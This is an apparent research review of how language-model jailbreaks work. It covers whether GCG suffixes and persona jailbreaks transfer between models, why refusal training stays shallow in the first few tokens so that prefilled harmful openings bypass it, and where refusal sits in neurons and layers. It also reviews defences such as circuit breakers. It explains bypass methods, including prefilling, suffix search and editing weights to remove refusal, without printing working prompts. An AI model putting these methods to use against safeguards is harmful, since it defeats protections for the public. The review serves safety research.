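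Suffixes that work on more requests may still be the ones that survive more edits. A suffix with a strong push should work on more requests, and it should also be more likely to keep working when an edit removes part of that push. Nobody seems to have measured both properties on the same suffixes. Researchers could start by scrambling the 1,200 suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues and checking whether those that work on half of the requests survive more edits than those that work on 2%. If both kinds broke equally easily, even a strong push would have to depend on a few exact tokens.

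## Does a jailbreak found on one model work on others?

Some jailbreaks work on models they weren't designed for, but optimised suffixes transfer much less reliably than researchers first thought. Transfer seems most likely when the jailbreak is written in ordinary language or the two models are closely related.

A suffix that works on many models probably exploits something they have in common, such as similar refusal training or similar ways of representing text, because one that relied on a quirk in a single model's weights shouldn't work on the others. Transfer between models also matters in practice, because an attacker can search for jailbreaks on an open model and then try them on a commercial one whose internals are private.

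### The claim of 2023

In the paper that introduced GCG, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on commercial models such as GPT-3.5. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, put the gain from suffixes made on Vicuna at around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. They describe this as a change in a score from GPT-4.1 mini, which didn't exist when the GCG paper came out in 2023. Zou and colleagues had counted answers without stock refusal phrases, so the figure may include some useless answers.

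Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. A suffix that works on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5 may therefore exploit a weakness that Vicuna acquired from ChatGPT, rather than one common to all language models.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They used the same three groups of source models as Zou and colleagues: Vicuna 7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each group they made three suffixes using 25 harmful requests, then measured how much adding each suffix to those requests raised the attack success rate. They counted any decrease as zero.

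The suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT 7B, and those made only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco 7B. But the average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. These three models answered none of the 25 plain requests, so a gain of zero means that three suffixes failed in all 75 attempts.

These three models had all gone through preference optimisation for safety. Three others among the 13 had too, and suffixes also transferred poorly to them. Meade and colleagues then made suffixes on these six models, singly and in pairs, to see whether suffixes from models that were harder to jailbreak would transfer better, but they didn't. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

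The failure of these suffixes to transfer within one model family is only weak evidence that suffixes are accidents, because many of them barely worked on the model they were made for. On Llama 2 13B, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers, and the average gain was 4 percentage points, so the third must have worked on about three of its 25 requests.

The results don't contradict the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't deny that some suffixes can jailbreak preference-trained models, but they argue that most GCG runs don't produce suffixes that work on most other models. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), drops "not universal" from its title and describes the suffixes in its abstract as "not consistently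 transferable".

### Does preference training make the difference?

Meade and colleagues also tested models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone. They made three of these themselves from the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which lacks Meta's chat training. They trained one on the chat version's answers, another on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, and the third on synthetic answers based on a few written guidelines. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over five test sets.

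| Model | Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| Starling 7B (beta) | Preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2 7B | Fine-tuning on Llama 2 Chat's answers | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca 7B | Fine-tuning with safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign 7B | Fine-tuning on synthetic answers | 4.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning on shared conversations | 12.0% |
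| Koala 7B | Fine-tuning on other models' answers | 20.4% |

DistilLlama2, which was trained to imitate Llama 2 Chat, refuses harmful requests almost as reliably as Llama 2 Chat when no jailbreak suffix is added. But GCG, an automated search for such suffixes, found effective ones for DistilLlama2 within the first few steps, while on Llama 2 Chat the search was slow and often failed. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference must come from later training. Evidently, a model can learn when to refuse by copying another model's answers without also learning to resist suffixes.

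Suffixes made on other models also worked better on the fine-tuned models, particularly Koala and Saferpaca, than on Llama 2 and Starling. For each target, Meade and colleagues report the best result from about twenty groups of source models. This exaggerates how often suffixes transferred to the fine-tuned models, but it makes the failures on Llama 2 and Starling more convincing, because even the best source group gave almost no transfer.

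It is less clear that preference optimisation itself caused the resistance. The companies behind the preference-trained models may also have used more safety data, or better data. Llama 2 and Starling also had a system prompt that told them to avoid harmful content, while the one for Vicuna and Guanaco only asked for helpful and polite answers. OpenChat 3.5, which hadn't gone through preference optimisation for safety, had the cautious prompt and also resisted some of the suffixes. Gemma is better evidence for the training explanation, because it resisted them without a system prompt.

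GPT-3.5 is a counterexample, because suffixes transferred to it even though OpenAI had trained it on preference data. Its relationship with Vicuna might explain this. If so, a close enough relationship between two models can outweigh the protection from preference training, at least at the level GPT-3.5 had.

The measurements also have limits. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, so a longer search may still jailbreak a model that appears resistant. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled answers as harmful or safe without checking whether they were useful. It received at most 64 tokens of each answer, so it could have missed harmful content that came later.

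Meade and colleagues also took only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable token. When Angell and colleagues drew ten answers to each of their jailbreak prompts, nearly one prompt in five produced scores as low as 0 and as high as 1. A suffix that worked on another model 30% of the time could easily have counted as a complete failure in Meade and colleagues' test.

### Measuring how alike two models are

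If only some pairs of models share weaknesses, it should be possible to predict which ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reviews several explanations for transfer between image classifiers, including similar gradients and the shared non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Angell and colleagues looked for a similar explanation in language models, using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

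The study applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected about two million answers. A jailbreak's strength is its average StrongREJECT score over ten answers from the source model. The jailbreak counts as a success on the target model if at least one of ten answers from that model scores 0.5 or higher.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If G and G′ are the sets of all such pairings in two models, the similarity is

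m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of pairings the models share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two models that agree on 44 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt have a similarity of 44/156, or 0.28. Unrelated lists would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, for a similarity of 0.005. The measure compares neighbours rather than the activations themselves, so it works for models with different numbers of dimensions.

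For each pair of models, the researchers then used the AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The AUROC is the chance that a jailbreak which works on the target was stronger on the source than one which fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every success was stronger on the source than every failure.

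A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. It also predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs, but it never did so poorly for highly similar ones. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 distinct pairs, and in four of these both models come from the same family. The 380 pairs in the full comparison are 190 distinct pairs, each counted twice, because the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer. Averaging would also hide any pair in which jailbreaks transferred well in one direction and badly in the other.

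The AUROC doesn't measure how often jailbreaks transfer. If only two jailbreaks in a hundred worked on the target and they were the two strongest on the source, the AUROC would be perfect. Some of the predictive power may come from differences between the 33 strategies. A strategy that produces nonsense on every model will be weak on the source and fail on the target, even if the models' refusals have nothing in common.

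### Making two models more alike

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, since models in one family also tend to share training data and developers. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity directly. They fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless, and mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests.

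They did this with three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. At that level, about 59% of the neighbours on each model's list were also on the other's, up from about 44%. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the rise came early in training. The same procedure had almost no effect on two models from one family, perhaps because they were already about as similar as it could make them.

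As the similarity between student and teacher rose, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also had higher average success on the teacher. Suffixes optimised on the student after this training transferred better than those optimised on the original student, and the gain was larger for larger models.

The teacher never changes, so each jailbreak in the fixed set works on it as often as before. Only the student changes, and with it the list of jailbreaks that count as strong. Transfer can therefore rise either because the student has acquired the teacher's weaknesses or because jailbreaks that never worked on the teacher have stopped working on the student.

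In an example from Angell's talk, one persona jailbreak scored almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but did badly on its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's answers, Qwen resisted it much better. When a prompt drops off the list of strong jailbreaks in this way, measured transfer rises even though no jailbreak has become more effective on any model. The newly optimised suffixes are better evidence that the student acquired the teacher's weaknesses, because they are different prompts.

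The experiment also lacks a control that would show whether the teacher matters. Researchers could fine-tune the same student on its own answers or on an unrelated model's, and see whether transfer to the original teacher still rose. A listener at the talk suggested that any extra fine-tuning might have helped Qwen, and Angell agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to rule this out. The first version of the paper claims that greater similarity "causally improves" transfer, but the abstract of the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), says that raising similarity "systematically increases" it.

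### Personas and ciphers

Whether a jailbreak transfers depends on the kind of jailbreak as well as the pair of models. According to the conference abstract, jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. The first version lists all 33 strategies but doesn't report results for each one.

The abstract attributes the difference to natural-language jailbreaks exploiting ways of representing text that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. This fits the evidence that natural-language jailbreaks tolerate rewording better than suffixes do. A jailbreak that works because of its meaning should survive both rewording and a move to another model that understands that meaning.

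But a cipher can also fail because the model can't decode the request, rather than because it refuses. In an example from Angell's talk, a model partly misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and answered with harmless advice. Such an answer gets a low StrongREJECT score. So when a cipher works on a large model but fails on a small one, the reason may only be that the small model can't decode it.

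Angell suspected that persona jailbreaks and suffixes work through different mechanisms, and said that most current models refuse prompts with GCG suffixes. The many suffix studies on Vicuna and Llama 2 may therefore poorly predict which jailbreaks transfer between newer models.

### Why images transfer so badly

Jailbreaks hidden in images are the clearest case of failure to transfer between models. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and an attacker can optimise an image's pixels much as GCG optimises a suffix. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models. The images worked on the models they were made for but had little or no effect on others, even when they had been optimised against several models at once.

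This is surprising because altered images do transfer between ordinary image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where an attack acts. An attack on the input changes the text or pixels that every model receives, while an attack on the representation changes the activations inside a particular model.

They illustrate this with two networks that give identical outputs but represent inputs differently. The first turns an input x into activations φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second uses activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out when the output is computed, so any change to x has the same effect on both outputs.

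Suppose an attacker adds δ directly to the activations. The output of the first network changes by w · δ, and that of the second by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if Q preserves the component of δ along w. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the original effect. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%, and half the time the change works against the attacker. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below one in 300 million.

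The argument explains why attacks on activations should fail to transfer between models, but not why attacks on inputs do transfer. It considers two networks with identical outputs, which share every input weakness by definition, whereas real models differ in what they refuse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

Their experiments mostly support the distinction. In ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting points, changes to the pixels transferred, but changes to the activations mostly didn't. For language models, they optimised lists of numbers that replace ordinary tokens in the input. These attacks worked on the model they were optimised on but almost never on independently trained models with the same number of dimensions, although the attacks were unstable even on the original model.

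The same attacks did transfer among 13 closely related models, made by fine-tuning one small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saving it at several stages. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for these models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. So attacks on activations can also transfer if the models represent things in nearly the same way.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image in a vision-language model acts like a change to the activations. In the models they studied, a separately trained component called a projector converts the image into numbers that the language model can use, and each model's projector does this differently. When they bypassed the projector and optimised its output directly, the attacks transferred between models. Text suffixes also transferred between vision-language models, but a single suffix's success rate ranged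 from 0% to 100% across targets. Success tended to be higher when the source and target contained the same language model, so part of this transfer is between closely related models.

The conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), is only roughly right to say that text enters models through a shared tokenizer. Gemma and Starling use different tokenizers from Llama 2, so Meade and colleagues couldn't combine either of them with Llama 2 in one search. A copied suffix may therefore become different tokens on another model, and Jain and colleagues found that retokenisation alone stops a good share of GCG attacks. Some suffixes may fail on a new model for the same reason that they fail after a small edit. Differences in tokenizers can't explain the failures between the two sizes of Llama 2, which use the same one.

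### An old jailbreak on a new model

The most recent evidence comes from *Security Stress Test*, in which Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made plainly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had made for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request.

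Jailbroken models often give poor answers, but DeepSeek's model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. They also point out that DeepSeek can't correct copies people have already downloaded.

Their post doesn't give the number of requests or explain how they judged the answers. They also chose a jailbreak already known to work on the earlier model, so the result doesn't show how often jailbreaks in general survive an upgrade. But an attacker needs only one public prompt that always works. As with DistilLlama2, the model's refusal of every plain request didn't mean it would resist a jailbreak.

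### Refusal training or earlier representations?

Angell and colleagues conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. Safety training still matters a great deal, however. Suffixes rarely jailbreak Llama 2 Chat but easily jailbreak DistilLlama2, which was trained from the same pretrained weights.

In a related objection, a listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a Llama model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way, yet refuse very different requests. A similarity score based on harmless prompts would therefore rate the two versions as nearly identical. Angell replied that finding a correlation with such an indirect measure makes the result more impressive. That is fair, but it can't be used to determine how much of the shared weakness comes from refusal training.

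Both causes could operate together. In the previous experiments on transfer between requests, suffixes worked better when they pushed the activations further from refusal. Suppose Vicuna and Llama 2 represent a suffix similarly, so it pushes the activations of both models 4 units away from refusal. If the request alone is 3 units inside the refusal region on Vicuna but 7 units inside it on Llama 2, the suffix works on Vicuna and fails on Llama 2. A third model that represents the suffix differently might have its activations pushed by almost nothing, and the suffix would then fail however weak that model's refusal training was.

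A suffix that fails on Llama 2 because it moves the model too little along its refusal direction could still succeed if the search continued until the shift was larger. If a suffix doesn't move the target along that direction at all, it works on the source model only because of something peculiar to that model. Success rates count both cases as failures. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how far each failed suffix moves the target along its refusal direction, but Meade and colleagues measured only the models' answers.

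On this account, a model with weak refusal training is vulnerable to suffixes from many sources, while two models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same suffixes. This would explain why suffixes made on other models worked on Koala and Saferpaca, and why suffixes made on a model that had learned from ChatGPT worked on GPT-3.5. Either cause could explain the DeepSeek result, because two generations of models from one company probably share their refusal training and much of the training that came before it.

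## How deep does refusal training go?

Ordinary refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, although extra training can teach a model to stop a harmful answer well after it has begun. In some models, refusal depends on a small part of the network, but this doesn't by itself make those models easier to jailbreak with a prompt. Even when refusal extends further into the answer or depends on more of the network, a model may not refuse a request in an unfamiliar form.

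### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from. The chat models' refusals began in very uniform ways. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then made pretrained models, which had no refusal training, start their answers with refusal phrases. Without a supplied opening, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When the answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. So a pretrained model can already complete a refusal, and developers can get most of the safe behaviour just by making refusal openings more likely.

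To see whether refusal training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and gave both versions of the model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer. They compared the two predictions for token k using the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, q(v) is the pretrained model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the predictions are identical. As an invented example with only two possible tokens, if the chat model gives the first one a probability of 98% and the pretrained model gives it 5%, D is about 2.8. If the probabilities are 50% and 45%, D is only 0.005.

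For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence between the chat model and the pretrained model was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Partway through a harmful answer, the chat model predicts the next token much as the pretrained model would.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so refusal training can make a harmful answer almost impossible by making its first token almost impossible, while leaving the later tokens as likely as before. The model then seems safe until something else supplies the first token. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens the rate was 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five. But the rate levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some resistance remained later in the answer.

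The weakness hasn't gone away. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer.

Qi and colleagues found further evidence in fine-tuning, which can remove refusal as well as add it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on harmful answers changed its predictions most for the first few tokens, and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest, the rate rose to only 4.6%. For Gemma, the rate after fine-tuning was 81.6% without the penalty and 1.9% with it. Mainly protecting the first five tokens was almost enough to preserve refusal, at least for requests sent without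 a supplied opening.

### Why the training stops there

The training data is part of the explanation, because people who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it scores answers the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

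*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason why refusal training changes the opening of an answer much more than the rest. A pretrained model already tends to continue an answer the way it began. Suppose it gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1%, and each later token 98% given the tokens before it. The training loss is −log p, so it is 4.6 for the first token and 0.02 for each later one. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about fifty times larger at the first token.

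The paper proves a version of this for supervised fine-tuning with any fixed number of training steps, and extends the conclusion to direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that training concentrates gradients on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction.

But training on whole answers can suppress unsafe answers well past their opening tokens, even if most of the gradient falls on the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged version. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training.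 Staged training also made the models more resistant to supplied openings.

Models' activations also seem to contain the information needed to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into partly written answers, and read the model's activations there. Harmful answers became easier to tell from harmless ones as the answers got longer, and the difference was much clearer at the inserted tokens than at the last token of the answer. A model can therefore keep writing a harmful answer even as the evidence of harm in its activations grows. *HARC* reported similarly late signals with DAN and PAIR.

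### Teaching a model to change course

Qi and colleagues proposed a simple repair. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that breaks in at that point. Training minimises

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

so the model learns to refuse even after starting to comply. In half of the cases k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The refusal interrupts the text abruptly, often in the middle of a sentence, and no human annotator would be likely to write such an answer. The theory about gradients suggests why these examples help. A pretrained model expects the harmful answer to continue, so the loss is high exactly where the refusal has to begin.

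The researchers applied this training to Llama 2 7B Chat, using 256 harmful requests. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that its ordinary behaviour wouldn't change. These are the attack success rates in percent, according to a GPT-4 judge that counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
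| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The cost was small. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions, Llama 2's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

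The repair cut the success rate of supplied openings by more than 90%, but that of suffixes by only 50% to about 70%. If suffixes worked only by making the model begin by agreeing, the two rates should have fallen by similar amounts. The difference is consistent with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that an agreeing opening is only part of a suffix's effect. A suffix also stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it may keep weakening refusal after the first few words.

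Some of the improvement against suffix attacks may come from additional ordinary refusal training, since half of the new safety examples were ordinary refusals. The suffix search also still tried to make the model begin by agreeing, which no longer guarantees a harmful answer once the model has learned to switch to a refusal. A search with a better target might succeed more often, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks designed around the fix may defeat it.

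They didn't test whether the suffixes that still worked were more fragile than before. These suffixes might be, because each one now has to prevent refusal for longer and may succeed by a smaller margin. An easy test would be to scramble a few characters of the suffixes that work on each version of the model.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, a large set of simple units called neurons that process each token separately. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons that control refusal in Qwen3-4B, an open model.

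They first reduced the choice between refusing and complying to one number. Before choosing its first token, a model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The researchers defined

F = (average score of refusal openings) − (average score of agreeing openings)

so the model should refuse when F is positive. The sign of F matched what the model then wrote for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three families of models.

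Next, they ran each prompt normally and again with its most telling words misspelt, which gives the model different tokens. They ranked each neuron n by

I = c × Δa

where Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs, and c is how strongly the neuron's output pushes F up or down. A neuron ranks highly only if it both reacts to the misspelling and influences the choice. This ranking takes two runs per prompt, whereas testing every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands.

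The top 50 of the model's 350,208 feed-forward neurons were all in the last fifth of its layers. Setting their outputs to zero lowered F by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Doing the same to 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a set of fifty neurons controls how Qwen refuses harmful requests, but not whether it does. Without those neurons, the model changed the form of its response to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but it complied with only three requests, each time with a disclaimer. In 296 cases, it replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical.

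Another test in the same paper seems to contradict this. The researchers removed the same 50 neurons, tested 14 prompts that the model had refused, and counted 12 of the new answers as compliance. But they used only the first 60 tokens of each answer, and they may have counted warnings as compliance. If so, this 86% is close to the 80% of responses that changed form in the larger test. The larger test is more informative because it separates warnings from harmful answers.

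Liu and colleagues believe that the warnings come from knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, and that later training added a thin layer of refusal phrases on top. That is plausible, but they removed neurons from a finished chat model, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced the warnings.

The concentration also varies between models. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered F by 39% on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect on Gemma 2 9B. With 1,000 neurons removed, Llama 3.2 no longer refused any of the 12 test prompts it had refused before, but about half of its answers were partly garbled because the removal had also damaged the model in general.

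Attention heads can matter more than neurons for refusal. Liu and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which disabling a single head in Llama 2 raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%.

### Does surgery reveal weakness to prompts?

Liu and colleagues work for the security company Palo Alto Networks. In a blog post, *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, the company's research team, Unit 42, describes the result as evidence that refusal sits in a "thin template layer" rather than a robust, distributed defence. The team leaves out the finding that the model almost never complied after losing that layer. They recommend adding external filters and promote the company's own.

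Unit 42 also suggests a score for comparing the fragility of models. It measures how much the feed-forward network in the last layer contributes to F, relative to the signal from earlier layers. Across 13 models, the score explained 81% of the variation in how much F fell when researchers removed the top neurons, but this doesn't show that it also predicts jailbreaks.

Someone who writes a prompt can only choose its tokens, which affect the whole network, and can't directly switch off a neuron. A component can therefore be essential to refusal but hard to influence through a prompt.

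Llama 2 7B Chat seems easier to break by changing its internals than by changing the prompt. Disabling one attention head or removing the refusal direction makes it answer many harmful requests, yet it refused all harmful requests without a suffix in Meade and colleagues' tests and resisted suffixes developed on other models. Gemma 2 may be the reverse. Removing neurons had no effect on the 9-billion-parameter version, while Ben-Tov and colleagues found many suffixes that worked on the 2-billion-parameter version. This is only a hint, because the two versions may differ in other ways.

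Concentrating refusal in one component could still help an attacker if prompts can affect that component. Role-plays appear to do this, since Chowdhury and colleagues restored many refusals in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the outputs of only three attention heads. A fair test of Unit 42's score would be to run the same jailbreaks on all 13 models and check whether they succeed more often on the models with high scores.

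Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can edit its weights to remove refusal. They can also write the opening of the model's answer or fine-tune the refusals away, so spreading refusal more evenly through the network would block only the first of these methods.

### Answering from a middle layer

Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, studied models that can save computation by answering before the last layer. They used versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with extra output modules, called exits, after layers 15, 18 and 21 of 32. Each exit had been trained to imitate the full model's predictions, while the original weights stayed fixed. They then ran GCG against each exit and the full model, on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

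Suffixes succeeded on 28% of requests to the full Llama 3 model in both benchmarks, but on only 4% and 2% at the earliest exit. The earliest exit gave Llama 2 little protection, as suffixes still succeeded on 36% and 46% of requests, compared with 44% and 54% for the full model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that Llama 3's weakness is almost entirely in its later layers, while Llama 2's extends across its layers.

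But early exits are also less capable. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, Llama 3 scored 62.1% with all its layers and 31.0% at the earliest exit, not far above guessing. A model that weak may fail to write a useful harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse, and the success rate doesn't distinguish that failure from a refusal. Najmuldeen and Mousavi point out that adding suffixes didn't lower capability much further at any exit, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because the early exits were already weak without them.

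The exit after layer 18 is a fairer comparison. It scored 61.4% on MMLU, almost the same as the full model, but suffixes succeeded on only 12% of requests from one benchmark and none from the other. Llama 3's later layers may add some vulnerability. But this exit did much worse than the full model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, scoring 58.1% compared with 79.2%. To learn where refusal happens, researchers would need to count actual refusals at each exit, including for requests without a suffix.

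### Which wordings does refusal cover?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential account of gaps in safety training's coverage, proposes two reasons why the training fails.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when refusal training covers a much narrower range of languages, styles and formats than pretraining. The model can then understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. The past-tense results look like an example of this, even though the past tense is common.

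The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If the prompt asks for a particular persona or format, the model may have to break character or ignore the format to refuse. The suffixes that make a model write structured lists fit this explanation.

Many jailbreaks probably exploit both gaps in training coverage and the conflict between helping and refusing. A role-play, for example, puts the request in an unusual setting and gives the model instructions that conflict with refusing. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different solutions. Training on examples in the missing language or style may fix a gap in coverage, but no amount of data removes the conflict, so developers have to decide which aim should take priority.

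Mismatched generalisation is also a reason to expect that larger models won't fix the problem on their own. As a model learns to understand more ciphers, dialects and indirect hints, it can recognise harmful requests in more forms, and refusal training has to cover those forms too. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, and infers that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely. If so, this training is unlikely to work against kinds of attack it didn't include.

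The inference is weaker than it sounds, because an ability the model already has can be general. If a model already represents harmfulness across many wordings, training that connects this representation to refusal could generalise widely. The evidence so far is mixed. Training GPT-3.5 to refuse past-tense requests carried over to new past-tense requests, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't show that it carried over to a different framing.

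Coverage and token depth can partly make up for each other. If unfamiliar wording hides the harm in a request, the answer may make it obvious, and a model that can still refuse after fifty tokens has another chance to detect it. *Any-Depth Alignment* found stronger signals later in harmful answers, which suggests that this could work.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training tries to improve refusal by generating attacks during training and teaching the model to refuse them. In its general form, it looks for model weights θ that minimise

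average over x of [ max over s in S of L(θ; x, s) ]

where x is a harmful request, s is a change to the prompt from some set S, and L is the loss for failing to refuse. The inner search looks for the change that works best against the current model, and the outer step adjusts the model to resist it. This is expensive, because each search takes many queries, and it prepares the model only for the kinds of change in S.

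Narrow training can have side effects and can fail to generalize. Training Zephyr 7B against GCG suffixes also made it less likely to answer harmless questions with random characters attached. Ford and colleagues' digit classifier resisted small adversarial changes, but that resistance didn't extend to random noise.

Circuit breakers act on the model's activations instead of its choice of words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models on harmful answers with a loss that penalises any remaining similarity between the new activations and the original ones. In simplified form, the loss is

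max(0, cos(a_new, a_old)) + ‖b_new − b_old‖

where a stands for activations on harmful text and b for activations on harmless text. The first term disrupts the processing that harmful answers depend on, and the second keeps ordinary behaviour the same. The model doesn't have to recognise a jailbreak or begin with a refusal. If an attack gets it to start a harmful answer, the disrupted activations should make the rest useless.

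This targets token depth directly, and in principle it should work however the attacker words the prompt. But later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler reported that a modified attack on the token vectors still broke the protected models. An attacker who can send only text can't alter those vectors, so the result doesn't show that a prompt would also work, but it does show that the harmful ability could still be recovered.

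A third approach is to have the model think about safety before it answers. Reasoning models write out their working first, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains them to consult written safety rules as they do. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation, commits to a decision and then replies.

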